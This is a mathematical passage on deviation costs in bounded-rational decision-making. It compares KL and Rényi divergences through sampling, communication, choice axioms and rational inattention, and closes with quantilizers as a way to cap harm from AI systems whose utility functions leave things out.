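Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* that functional information is a lower bound on the number of bits any method must use, and that some method always comes within 1.45 bits of it. For each action, let w(ℓ) be the share of situations in which the policy gives the action at least ℓ times its default probability. The area under w is 1, so w can be treated as a probability density. Functional information is the entropy of this density, −∫ w log₂ w dℓ, averaged over the actions. In the example, w is 1 up to ℓ = 0.538 and 1/2 from there to 1.462, which gives 0.462 bits.

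If the decision-maker takes the good option with probability r, this cost is 2r − 1 bits. Because the cost is linear in r, the decision-maker has no reason to compromise between the default and always taking the good option. It should stay at the default when α is above 0.72 per nat and take the good option every time when α is below that. The exponential tilt would never be the best policy.

When many decisions are sent together, KL again approximates the communication needed, and the number of bits per decision tends to I as the batch grows. *Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (2025) traces this result to Winter, who allowed a small error in the simulated policy, and to Bennett and colleagues, who removed the error. For 100 decisions like the one above, the total KL is 16.0 bits. Sending them one at a time takes 46.2 bits on average, while a single joint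 message takes fewer than 20.5 by Li's bound for batches.

The shorter message requires a much longer search. With Li and El Gamal's method, the deliberating part must examine about as many draws, on average, as the largest value of p/q before it can be sure that no later draw will win. For the batch of 100, that is more than 10¹⁶ draws. Flamich and colleagues also consider a penalty that rises exponentially with message length, in which case a Rényi version of functional information replaces the ordinary one. So even for communication, the appropriate measure depends on the batch size and on how steeply the penalty rises with message length.

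### Draws from the default

Rejection sampling can draw an action from the tilted policy by sampling from the default until it accepts one. The average number of draws is the largest value of p/q, which is 2.65 in the running example, while exp(KL) is only 1.38. Grau-Moya and colleagues give exp(KL) as a lower bound on the average number of draws. The bound holds because KL is the average of log(p/q) under p, and an average can't exceed the largest value.

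Rejection sampling can need far more draws than exp(KL). Suppose an action has a default probability of one in a million and the new policy raises it to 1%, taking the difference from a single common action. KL is 0.082, so exp(KL) is 1.09, but rejection sampling needs 10,000 draws on average. It has to discard nearly all the draws of the common action to bring the rare one up to its new share.

If the number of draws is the limiting resource, the cost corresponds to the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and the tilt uses draws inefficiently. In the running example, rejecting A and accepting B or C takes 2 draws on average and gives an expected utility of 1.4, while the tilt takes 2.65 draws and gives 1.35.

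A deadline changes the policy again. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider a sampler that draws its action from the default if it has accepted nothing after a fixed number of draws. With a limit of three draws in the running example, the policy is (0.256, 0.294, 0.450), a mixture of the tilt and the default. Tilting the default does not produce this policy at any temperature, so an observer would not infer a KL cost from it.

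A decision-maker can use *importance sampling* to evaluate a policy p without carrying it out. It weights each observation from acting under q by p/q to estimate an average under p. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient.

"About" allows a lot of room here. In the form that *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, the theorem concerns a sample of exp(KL + t) draws. The average relative error is then at most

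e^(−t/4) + 2 √P( log(p/q) > KL + t/2 ),

where P is the probability under the new policy. The first term alone falls to 1% only when the sample is 10⁸ times exp(KL). For a single three-way choice, then, the theorem has little practical use. It becomes informative when one decision consists of many parts, such as a string of 100 choices with the example's probabilities. Here KL is 32.3 nats, and log(p/q) typically varies by about 7.7 around that value. Rejection sampling of whole strings would need exp(97.3) draws. If the choices were unrelated, however, the decision-maker could sample them one at a time, with about 265 draws in all.

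The number of draws needed also depends on how error is measured. In the example with the rare action, the weights should average 1, and nearly every draw gives 0.99. The average absolute error from one draw is 0.02, but the root-mean-square error is 10, because the rare action has a weight of 10,000. The mean squared error is chi-squared divided by the number of draws, so reducing the root-mean-square error to 1% takes about a million draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) ties the choice of divergence to the class of functions whose averages the sampler must get right. When chi-squared is infinite but KL is finite, accuracy over the class that matches KL requires about exp(KL) draws.

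Another simple procedure is to draw n actions from the default and keep the best. Suppose no two actions have the same utility, and let u be the share of the default that lies below a given action. The procedure keeps that action if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, so p/q = n u^(n−1). Under the new policy, log u averages −1/n, and therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties make the KL smaller than the formula gives. In the running example, the best of two draws gives the policy (0.25, 0.39, 0.36), with a KL of 0.141 instead of 0.193.

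Best-of-n sampling can't show that KL, rather than another divergence, measures the decision-maker's effort. KL stays within 1 nat of log n for every n, but the Rényi divergence of infinite order is exactly log n without ties, and the order-2 divergence is never more than 0.693 below it. The decision-maker also takes n draws, not log n. If each draw takes the same effort, total effort grows roughly as exp(KL), so each further nat takes more effort than the one before. Using that total as the penalty, like using the square of KL, makes the effective temperature vary from one decision to the next.

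### Comparisons

Search time depends on the procedure even when the starting and final policies are the same. Gottwald and Braun compare a search that eliminates options one by one with one that halves a sorted list at each step. The table covers both procedures and random draws, each applied to 1,024 equally likely options.

| Procedure | Narrowing to 512 options | Narrowing to 1 option |
|---|---|---|
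| Halving a sorted list (comparisons) | 1 | 10 |
| Drawing at random until an option qualifies (average draws) | 2 | 1,024 |
| Eliminating options one by one (eliminations) | 512 | 1,023 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.693 | 6.931 |

A different divergence measures the effort of each procedure. The number of halvings is proportional to KL. The number of random draws after the first is the chi-squared divergence, which is 1 for the first narrowing and 1,023 for the second. The number of eliminations is 1,024 times the total variation, which is 1/2 for the first narrowing and 1,023/1,024 for the second. The first halving takes about half of the total effort with elimination, while the last halving takes about half with random draws.

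Halving is by far the fastest of the three, but it needs an already sorted list. Sorting 1,024 options takes at least about 8,800 comparisons, which is worthwhile only if the decision-maker will use the list many times. Halving doesn't work on an unsorted heap of straws, because measuring one straw reveals nothing about the others. Gottwald and Braun's idea that KL is what remains after a decision-maker has improved its search fits problems where checking one option does reveal something about the others. Experiments on response times could test whether people search this way.

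KL is the right measure when the cost is an average of log(p/q) over the decision-maker's own choices. This is true of the minimum work in a very slow physical process, the extra message length from using an outdated code, and message length in the limit of large batches. Exact sampling from the default supports the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and estimation judged by squared error supports chi-squared. Most accounts of bounded rationality are about search time, which supports no single divergence until one specifies the algorithm.

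## Can observed choices show that the cost is KL?

Some axioms constrain only a decision-maker's choices, which an observer can record without seeing how it searches. An experiment could therefore refute these axioms. If people obeyed them, their behaviour would support a KL cost without any assumption about energy, messages or algorithms.

### From Luce's axiom to the exponential tilt

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition that links choices from different menus, where a menu is the set of options on offer. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) state it in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*. The probability of choosing an option from a menu must equal the probability of choosing anything in a smaller group that contains it, times the probability of choosing the option when only that group is on offer. In the running example with KL and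 α = 1, the probability of choosing B or C from the full menu is 0.821, and the probability of choosing C when A is missing is 0.644. Their product is 0.529, the probability of choosing C from the full menu.

When all probabilities are positive, the axiom holds exactly when the odds between two options do not depend on a third. The table gives the odds of C against B at α = 1, with and without A on the menu. When A is removed, the default probabilities of the remaining options keep the same proportions.

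| Cost | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| KL with p and q exchanged | 2.55 | 1.72 |
| Chi-squared | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Under chi-squared, removing A even changes which of the other two is the more likely choice.

Luce proved that choices with positive probabilities satisfy his axiom exactly when every option has a fixed weight and the choice probabilities are proportional to the weights. His theorem does not determine how the weights depend on utility. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2023) point out in *Decomposable Stochastic Choice* that, on a given scale of utility, the weight can be any positive function of utility. For instance, it could be the utility itself, so that an option with utility 2 is chosen twice as often as one with utility 1.

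The exponential appears once the utilities vary. Treat "action x with utility u" as an option in its own right, with weight w(x, u), and suppose that raising every utility by the same amount c leaves the choices unchanged. This holds for any decision-maker that maximises expected utility minus a cost that does not depend on the utilities, because every policy's score rises by c. The odds between x and y then stay the same, so

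w(x, u + c) / w(x, u) = w(y, v + c) / w(y, v)

for all actions x and y and all utilities u and v. Both sides therefore equal some function h(c) that depends on nothing else. Raising utilities by c and then by d gives h(c + d) = h(c) h(d). If higher utility makes an option more attractive, h(c) must be exp(c/α) for some positive α, and so

w(x, u) = w(x, 0) exp(u/α).

When all utilities are zero, the decision-maker follows its default, so w(x, 0) is proportional to q(x). The policy is then the exponential tilt of the default for every utility function, and an earlier proof showed that a decision-maker whose policy is always this tilt has a KL cost. Weights equal to utilities fail the shift condition, because adding 10 to utilities of 1 and 2 lowers the odds from 2 to 1.09.

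Sandomirskiy and Tamuz derive the exponential rule without assuming Luce's axiom. They require that options with equal outcomes in the same menu have equal probabilities, which amounts to a uniform default. They also require *decomposability*, which restates system independence as a prediction that people make unrelated choices independently, with the same probabilities as when they face each one alone. Under mild extra assumptions, the only rules that satisfy decomposability are exponential, with the same temperature in every decision. Luce's axiom then follows. They also prove that a rule that approximately satisfies decomposability must be close to an exponential one, which matters because real behaviour satisfies it approximately at best.

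### The third option

Luce's axiom has a well-known counterexample, which Sandomirskiy and Tamuz credit to the economist Gérard Debreu. A traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. Then a blue bus, identical except for its colour, becomes available. Under Luce's axiom the car and the red bus remain equally likely, so each of the three vehicles has probability 1/3. Most people would expect the car to stay at 1/2 and the buses to share the rest. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz add that experiments and travel data from 1963 onwards also count against the axiom, especially when options are close substitutes.

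This evidence refutes the combination of a KL cost and a default that keeps its proportions when the menu changes, but not a KL cost by itself. If the arrival of the blue bus changes the default from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the car keeps its probability of 1/2 under the tilt, as with the duplicated actions discussed earlier. But an observer who lets the default change freely between menus can fit any set of positive probabilities, so the choices can't test whether the cost is KL.

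A KL cost can also fit choices that violate Luce's condition if the temperature depends on the menu. The odds between B and C then change with the temperature, even though the cost within each menu is still KL. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) combine an entropic cost of reducing randomness with axioms that relax Luce's condition.

### Which costs fit which choices

Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, gave an economic account of the tilt in which a decision-maker must make an effort to implement the outcome it wants. They subtract the disutility of this effort from utility, and use axioms about the effort rather than the choices to single out one disutility function. That function produces the multinomial logit, the economists' name for the exponential rule.

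Their account does predict how much a menu is worth. A menu of ten options, each with utility u, is worth u to a decision-maker with a KL cost and a uniform default. To a decision-maker with an entropy bonus and no default, the same menu is worth u + α log 10, or about u + 2.303α, because the bonus grows with the number of options. Both pick each option one time in ten, so only their choices between menus could distinguish them.

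Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) start from observed choices in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*. They ask when a person behaves as if maximising

Σ [ u(x) p(x) − c(p(x)) ],

where c is a strictly convex cost function, the same for every option and every menu. The cost c(p) = α p log p gives the exponential rule, and other functions give other rules. They prove that two conditions on positive choice probabilities are each equivalent to this form, provided the observer has seen choices from all menus of two and three options.

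- *Ordinal IIA* ("independence of irrelevant alternatives") requires that some increasing function f exist for which the ratio f(p(x))/f(p(y)) is the same in every menu that contains x and y. Luce's axiom is the case f(p) = p.
- *Acyclicity* rules out certain cycles in the comparisons of probabilities. Among other things, if x is more likely than y in one menu, it must be more likely in all of them.

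Choices under the economist John Harsanyi's cost, c(p) = −log p, satisfy Ordinal IIA but violate Luce's axiom. For utilities 0, 1 and 2, the best option is 1.45 times as likely as the second best. Removing the worst option raises this ratio to 1.62, whereas Luce's axiom requires it to stay the same. The two options' values of 1/p differ by 1 in both menus, so Ordinal IIA holds with f(p) = exp(−1/p).

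A KL cost belongs to this family for any default, because α p log(p/q) equals α p log p minus α p log q. The last term is linear in p, so it acts like extra utility of α log q(x). In the running example at α = 1, the choices are equally consistent with a uniform default and utilities of −0.693, −0.204 and 0.391. A chi-squared cost with the running default lies outside the family, because removing A from the menu reverses the ranking of B and C. Choices from two menus could therefore rule it out by violating acyclicity, but only if the default keeps its proportions across the two menus.

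Within the family, only the entropy cost yields choices that satisfy Luce's axiom. Preferences over randomising itself can allow more than one cost. Rommeswinkel (2025) applies the standard axioms of expected utility to a setting where mixing options may have value in itself, and obtains both the Shannon and the Tsallis entropies.

Even a perfect fit to the tilt would not show that leaving the default has a cost for the person. Someone with no such cost could produce the same probabilities by picking the option with the highest perceived utility, if perception includes random error. This happens when the perceived utility of option x is U(x) + α log q(x) + α ε(x), where the errors ε(x) are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Choices from fixed menus can therefore support the claim that the cost, if there is one, is KL, but they can't show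 that there is one.

### Choices under time pressure

Varying the deadline helps separate the default from the utilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues let the temperature depend on the time available and keep the utilities and the default fixed. They give axioms that hold exactly when choices have this form, so choice data could refute the model.

Under KL, the log-odds of C against A differ from their default value by (U(C) − U(A))/α. Dividing this difference by the corresponding difference for B against A cancels the temperature α, so the ratio is the same at every deadline. In the running example it is 2. Under chi-squared, the ratio changes with the temperature, from 1.89 at α = 4 to 1.63 at α = 1. Choices observed at three deadlines, together with a known default, would therefore be enough to compare the two costs without knowing the utilities.

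*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) reports data of this kind from thirty people recruited online. They solved puzzles made of six patches of black and white circles. They had to pick the colours of three central circles so that every patch contained at least one match, and only one of the eight possible answers worked. After 90 training trials of 10 seconds each, they completed 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without being told the length in advance. Four of the test puzzles were familiar from training and a fifth was new.

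For each person, Ortega and Stocker fitted a utility for every answer to every puzzle and a temperature for every duration. The average KL divergence between observed and fitted choices was 0.0347 bits, compared with 0.0498 bits without a default. The inverse temperature rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time available.

The comparison supports a default, since people with less time fell back on answers that had often been right. But it gives little evidence that the cost is KL, because both models use the exponential rule and Ortega and Stocker fitted no other divergence. They also did not measure the default separately, but used each person's overall frequency of answers in the test, which already includes the results of deliberation.

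### The cost of attention

An average policy is the right default in the theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced to model people who can't attend to everything. The world is in one of several states, a person has beliefs π(s) about which, and paying attention makes the person's actions depend on the state. Let p_s be the policy in state s and p̄ the average policy across states. For any default q,

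Σ π(s) KL(p_s‖q) = Σ π(s) KL(p_s‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖q).

The last term is zero only when q = p̄, so the average policy is the default with the lowest average cost. The remaining sum is the mutual information between state and action, and α times it is the Shannon cost of attention. The person therefore incurs the usual KL cost in every state, but chooses the default in advance to suit the whole mixture of states.

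Suppose the person must guess which of two states holds and gains 1 for a correct guess, with α = 1. If one state has probability 0.6, the best default puts probability 0.716 on guessing it. If it has probability 0.8, the best default puts probability 1 on guessing it, and the person acquires no information. With a fixed default that represents habit and gives both guesses positive probability, the person would still make each guess some of the time.

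Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, characterise this cost by a person's choices in each state. Their key axiom is *invariance under compression*. If two states give every available action the same payoff, merging them into one state with their combined probability must not change behaviour.

We can see what the axiom excludes by looking at costs equal to the expected change in a convex function of the person's beliefs, where the function doesn't depend on the initial beliefs. Economists call these costs *uniformly posterior separable*. The Shannon cost uses the function Σ b log b, where b runs over the probabilities of the states, and a simple rival uses Σ b². Suppose a signal moves beliefs about two states from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), and suppose each state is then split in two by adding an irrelevant coin toss to its description.

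| Function of beliefs | Cost with two states | Cost with four states |
|---|---|---|
| Σ b log b | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Σ b² | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Under the rival cost, the same attention costs half as much after the split, so the person would attend more closely because of a detail that doesn't matter. Caplin's research page *Attention and Information Theoretic Data Engineering* describes the Shannon cost as the only one that is both invariant and uniformly posterior separable.

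The axiom suits a person who can ignore irrelevant distinctions without effort, but it also implies that similar situations are no harder to tell apart than very different ones. Suppose a screen shows 100 dots, each red or blue, and the person wins a prize for saying correctly which color has more. Screens with 51 and 99 blue dots give the same payoffs for each answer, so the axiom lets us merge them, and the person must answer correctly equally often on both.

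### When repeated experiments must add up

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) replace this account in *The Cost of Information*. They attach a cost to an experiment, meaning a set of possible signals whose probabilities depend on the state, and require four things:

- Experiments that are equally informative cost the same.
- The cost of two independent experiments is the sum of their costs.
- An experiment that works with probability 1/2 and otherwise yields nothing costs half as much as one that always works, and likewise for other probabilities.
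- The cost is continuous in a weak technical sense.

The Shannon cost violates the second requirement. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or tails 80% of the time. One flip costs 0.193α and two cost 0.319α. Infinitely many flips, which reveal the bias for certain, cost only 0.693α, about 3.6 times as much as one, because the mutual information can't exceed the initial uncertainty. Pomatto and colleagues reject this falling marginal cost for anyone who has to produce the information, such as a company that pays for each customer it surveys. Their axiom is compatible with additivity over independent decisions, which the Shannon cost does satisfy, because two flips of the same coin give information about one unknown, whereas choosing lunch and choosing a chess move involve two.

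The only costs that meet the four requirements are

Σ β(s, t) KL(μ_s‖μ_t),

where μ_s gives the probabilities of the signals in state s, the sum runs over ordered pairs of states, and each β(s, t) ≥ 0 sets how hard it is to tell s from t. KL survives, but in a different role. When each signal recommends one action, μ_s is the policy in state s, so the cost depends on how far the policies for different states differ from one another. No default appears. For two states, the earlier theorem of Mu and colleagues leaves a weighted sum of Rényi divergences, and the third requirement removes every order except 1.

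The new cost doesn't depend on the person's beliefs either. Under the Shannon cost, the coin flip costs 0.193α to someone with even odds on the bias, but 0.073α to someone already 90% sure of it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) observes that a cost set from outside, such as a market price, should be the same whatever the buyer believes.

The coefficients β(s, t) also let the cost depend on how similar the states are. For quantities on a line, Pomatto and colleagues make them inversely proportional to the squared distance between the states. In the dot task, accuracy then rises smoothly as one colour becomes more common. They also compare two questions about income per head in the United States, which they assume is a whole number of dollars from 20,000 to 80,000. Finding out whether the number is odd or even costs over 6,000 times as much as finding out, with the same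 accuracy, whether it is above 50,000. Under the Shannon cost with uniform beliefs, the two questions cost the same. That is sensible for someone reading the figure in a newspaper, where the last digit is as easy to read as the first, and Pomatto and colleagues accept that Sims had this kind of processing in mind.

Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford keep more of the Shannon model. As Pomatto and colleagues describe their account, a person's beliefs drift continuously as information arrives, and the cost depends on which states are neighbours. Mutual information is a special case of these neighbourhood-based costs. With suitable neighbourhoods, such costs also predict that accuracy in the dot task rises smoothly with the difference between the colours.

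### What people do when attention pays

The Shannon cost predicts that when a person guesses between two equally likely states, the log-odds of a correct guess equal the reward divided by α, so doubling the reward doubles the log-odds. The table compares this with the prediction from the cost proposed by Pomatto and colleagues, scaled so that both costs give the same accuracy at a reward of 1.

| Reward for a correct guess | Shannon cost | Cost of Pomatto and colleagues |
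|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.926 |

*Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports an experiment on how mistakes change with incentives. Subjects responded less to incentives than the Shannon model implies. The paper proposes a more general entropy with a weaker response, although the table shows that a cost without a default can also weaken the response.

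*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) reports a broader set of laboratory tests, including a task with 100 dots. People paid more attention when it was worth more, as any rational inattention model predicts. But the results were qualitatively inconsistent with a cost linear in Shannon entropy, which predicts a specific response to incentives and no effect of similarity between states. The best fit came from a generalisation that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

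The similarity failure conflicts with a single temperature for all states, but not necessarily with a KL cost. If the temperature is higher for telling 51 blue dots from 49 than for telling 99 from 1, a person could have a KL cost in each state and still do worse on the harder screens. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) identify a related gap, which is that both Luce's model and that of Fudenberg and colleagues ignore how differentiated the options are.

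Varying the reward while keeping the states fixed is the more direct test. If the cost is KL, with a constant temperature and an unchanged default, the log-odds must rise linearly with utility. If people's accuracy rises more slowly than that, they may have a different cost or a temperature that rises with effort, as when the cost is the square of KL, or they may value a doubled reward at less than twice as much. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize makes the last explanation less likely, because expected utility is proportional to the probability of winning.

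## What changes if the cost is a Rényi divergence?

If people's choices don't follow the exponential tilt, their cost may belong to another family. The Rényi divergences are the family closest to KL. Like KL, they add over independent decisions, and Mu and colleagues prove that every additive cost satisfying data processing is built from them.

### The optimal policy

Let R_a be the Rényi divergence of order a, and let S = Σ p^a q^(1−a), so that R_a = log S / (a − 1). The decision-maker maximises Σ p(x) U(x) − α R_a. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives

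U(x) − (aα/(a − 1)) × (p(x)/q(x))^(a−1) / S − λ = 0.

To find λ, multiply by p(x) and sum over the actions. The middle terms add up to aα/(a − 1), so λ = m − aα/(a − 1), where m is the expected utility of the policy p itself. Substituting this back and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = q(x) exp(R_a) [ 1 + (a − 1)(U(x) − m)/(aα) ]^(1/(a−1)).

The factor exp(R_a) is the same for every action and only scales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a exceeds 1, the bracket can be negative for a poor action, and the best policy then gives that action probability zero. Bercher (2008), in *On Some Entropy Functionals derived from Rényi Information Divergence*, found the same form for the distribution that minimizes Rényi divergence among those with a given mean.

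As a tends to 1, the bracket raised to its power tends to exp((U(x) − m)/α). The factor exp(−m/α) is the same for every action, so it is absorbed into the normalizing constant, leaving the exponential tilt. At any other order, m stays in the formula, and each action gains or loses probability according to how U(x) compares with m, the policy's own average.

Bercher calls this kind of solution "self-referential", because the policy depends on its mean and the mean depends on the policy. One way to find it is to guess the mean m, compute the policy, and use that policy's mean as the next guess. In the running example with order 2 and α = 1, starting from the default's expected utility of 0.7 gives 1.005, then 1.060 and 1.072, and eventually 1.076. The policy after one round is (0.325, 0.345, 0.330), the chi-squared policy from earlier, which compares actions with the default's average. The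 method fails at order 1/2, where a guess of 0.7 makes the bracket for C negative. Solving directly for the m that equals the mean of the policy it produces avoids this problem.

The odds between two actions depend on the rest of the menu because the decision-maker compares each action with the average, m. Removing A raises m, which changes the odds of C against B from 1.01 to 1.12 at order 2 and from 4.48 to 3.49 at order 1/2. These choices therefore violate Luce's axiom, even if the default keeps B and C in the same proportions.

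### Orders below and above 1

The table gives the best policies for A, B and C in the running example.

| α | Order 1/2 | KL | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.329, 0.308, 0.363 | 0.412, 0.317, 0.271 | 0.456, 0.311, 0.233 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.104, 0.163, 0.732 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.285, 0.355, 0.360 | 0, 0.600, 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.017, 0.034, 0.949 | 0.001, 0.027, 0.972 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

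At high temperatures the policies stay near the default, where a Rényi divergence of order a is roughly a times KL. This follows from a limit that van Erven and Harremoës give for neighbouring distributions. So the policy for order 2 at α = 4 is almost the same as the exponential tilt at α = 8, which is (0.456, 0.310, 0.234).

The shape of the bracket matters more for actions whose utility is further from the average. Consider an action whose utility is 10α below the policy's average. The tilt multiplies its default probability, relative to that of an average action, by exp(−10), or about 0.00005. At order 1/2 the factor is 1/11², or about 0.008, because probability falls as a power of the shortfall. At order 2 the action gets zero probability, because the cut-off is a shortfall of aα/(a − 1), which is 2α. Below order 1 no action drops out, because the marginal cost of lowering an action's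 probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The difference is greatest for rare actions with high utility. Below order 1, the bracket must stay positive for the best action, so that action's utility must exceed the policy's average by less than aα/(1 − a). Suppose an action with default probability one in a million has utility 5, everything else has utility 0, and α = 1. At order 1/2, the average utility must be above 4, so the decision-maker takes the rare action more than 80% of the time. The exponential tilt (order 1) takes it with probability 0.00015, and the order-2 policy with probability 0.0000035.

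The action's default probability hardly matters at order 1/2. If it were zero, KL would be infinite, but the best policy at order 1/2 would still take the action 80% of the time. Van Erven and Harremoës show that for orders below 1 the divergence is infinite only when no action has positive probability under both p and q. Giving an action zero default probability therefore rules it out under KL and higher orders, but not under lower orders.

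### What every order charges alike

As in the gas example, the cost is the same at every order when p/q is the same for every action that p keeps. At every order, therefore, choosing x with certainty costs −log q(x), and the random policy (0, 0.6, 0.4) costs log 2 ≈ 0.693. The order affects the cost only for policies that change the proportions among the actions they keep.

Higher orders therefore give a larger divergence for small adjustments but no larger a divergence for a complete switch, which explains the reversal in the table. At α = 4, the order-2 decision-maker moves less than the KL decision-maker. At α = 0.25, it switches completely to C, while the KL decision-maker still puts some probability on the other options.

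### A penalty and a limit

Under KL, a penalty per nat and a limit on the number of nats lead to the same set of policies. This equivalence depends on the cost being convex in p, meaning that the cost of a mixture of two policies is never more than the average of their costs. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence is convex in p for orders up to 1 but not for higher orders.

The failure of convexity is easy to see at infinite order, where the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q. The largest ratio is 1 for the default, which costs 0, and 2 for the policy (0, 0.6, 0.4), which costs 0.693. Their even mixture has a largest ratio of 1.5 and costs 0.405, more than the average of their costs, 0.347.

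With a penalty, the decision-maker jumps over such high-divergence mixtures. In the running example with an infinite-order penalty, the default and (0, 0.6, 0.4) are equally good at α = 1.01, and every mixture of them is worse. Below α = 0.65 the best policy is to take C every time. Apart from ties, one of these three policies is best at every temperature. At order 2 the jumps are smaller. At α = 0.782 two policies are optimal, approximately (0.08, 0.41, 0.51) and (0, 0.43, 0.57). At α = 0.49 the best policy is to take C every time, whereas the tilt at that temperature gives C probability 0.81.

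A limit on the divergence avoids this problem. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence is *quasi-convex* at every order, so a mixture of two policies never diverges from the default more than the further of the two does. The policies within a limit therefore form a convex set, and a decision-maker who improves its policy step by step can't get stuck at an inferior one. Under a limit, Rényi and Tsallis measures of the same order also lead to the same policies, as they did under a required utility. With a charge, they lead to different policies, such as (0.285, 0.355, 0.360) and (0.325, 0.345, 0.330) at order 2.

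### A cap on the ratio

A limit on the Rényi divergence of infinite order caps each action at t times its default probability. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy raises the best action to its cap, then the next best, until the total reaches 1. With t = 2.5 in the running example, C goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and B takes the remaining 0.5, which is below its own cap of 0.75. The policy is (0, 0.5, 0.5), with an expected utility of 1.5. No temperature gives this policy when the divergence is a penalty instead of a limit.

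The decision-maker would get the same policy by ranking the default's probability by utility, keeping the best 40%, and drawing at random from it. That 40% contains all of C's 0.2 and 0.2 of B's 0.3. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this rule for AI systems and called it a *quantilizer*. Her default might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. She was concerned that the utility function given to a powerful system will omit things its operators care about, and that a maximiser will find the actions where the omission matters most.

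The cap limits the damage. Let h(x) ≥ 0 be the harm done by action x, which the utility function leaves out. Then

expected harm under p = Σ q(x) (p(x)/q(x)) h(x) ≤ t Σ q(x) h(x).

If no action's probability exceeds t times its default probability, expected harm grows at most t-fold, whatever the harm is. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that sampling from the top 10% of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of following the default, and that no other strategy with this guarantee does better. The second claim holds because if some action had a ratio above t, a harm caused by that action alone would grow more than t-fold. Any strategy with the guarantee must therefore respect the cap, and the quantilizer has the highest expected utility under it. The exponential tilt at α = 1 has a largest ratio of 2.65 and an expected utility of 1.350, while a quantilizer with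 the same largest ratio reaches 1.529.

The post *when to use quantilization* uses this to consider how far to move from the default. Suppose the unseen harm averages k under the default. In the worst case it all lies on the action with the largest ratio, so the decision-maker is guaranteed only expected utility minus kt. This gives a rationale for a cost of deviation, although the cost is k times the exponential of the infinite-order divergence rather than a multiple of the divergence itself. In the running example, the best quantilizer's expected utility is 0.7t up to t = 2 and 1 + 0.2t from t = 2 to t = 5. If k is above 0.7, the decision-maker should stay at the default. If k is between 0.2 and 0.7, the best cap is 2, and if k is below 0.2, the decision-maker should take C every time.

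The same post notes that the argument holds only if the omitted effects are harms. Suppose A has an unrecorded benefit of 6, and B and C each have an unrecorded harm of 6. Under the default these effects average to zero, but the quantilizer with a cap of 2.5 never takes A, so its average is −6. If benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only following the default gives any guarantee. MIRI lists a similar weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

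### Guarantees at finite orders

A limit on a finite order above 1 still bounds the harm, but less tightly. Hölder's inequality, applied to the ratio p/q and the harm h, gives

expected harm under p ≤ exp( ((a − 1)/a) R_a ) × ( Σ q(x) h(x)^s )^(1/s), with s = a/(a − 1).

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves this bound in logarithmic form and credits it to Bégin and colleagues. At infinite order, s is 1 and the bound is the same as the quantilizer's. At order 2, the bound uses the average *squared* harm under the default, so rare disasters weigh more heavily. As a tends to 1, s grows without limit and the bound becomes uninformative, because it approaches the largest harm any action can do.

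If an event has probability ε under the default policy, the inequality implies that its probability under the new policy is at most (ε exp(R_a))^((a−1)/a). *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) states the inequality as a lower bound on the event's probability under the reference distribution.

KL has a guarantee of a different kind, which follows from treating harm as if it were utility. The highest attainable value of expected harm minus KL/c is (1/c) log Σ q exp(c h), for any positive c, and therefore

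expected harm under p ≤ [ KL + log Σ q(x) exp(c h(x)) ] / c.

Information theorists call this the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Its right side includes the average of an exponential of the harm, which can be infinite when the harm has a heavy tail. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) avoids this problem by using Hölder's inequality.

To see the size of the gap, suppose a single event has a default probability of one in a million and the divergence is limited to log 2.5 = 0.916 at every order.

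| Order of the divergence | Largest probability the event can have |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 1 (KL) | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.0012 |
| Infinite | 0.0000025 |

If the event causes one million units of harm, its expected harm is 1 unit under the default policy. It can rise to 88,000 under the KL limit, but only to 2.5 under the cap.

These are worst cases over all policies within the limit, and the exponential tilt is only one of those policies. Under the tilt, no action's ratio can exceed exp((highest utility − default's expected utility)/α), which is 3.67 in the example at α = 1. A KL penalty therefore also protects against omitted harms as long as the recorded utilities are modest. This protection fails when the utility function is badly wrong about something rare. If the running example had a fourth action with default probability one in a million and a mistaken utility of 20, the tilted policy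 would choose it 99% of the time at α = 1. A cap of 2.5 on the ratio would limit that action's probability to 2.5 in a million, however large the mistake.

### What remains of the axioms

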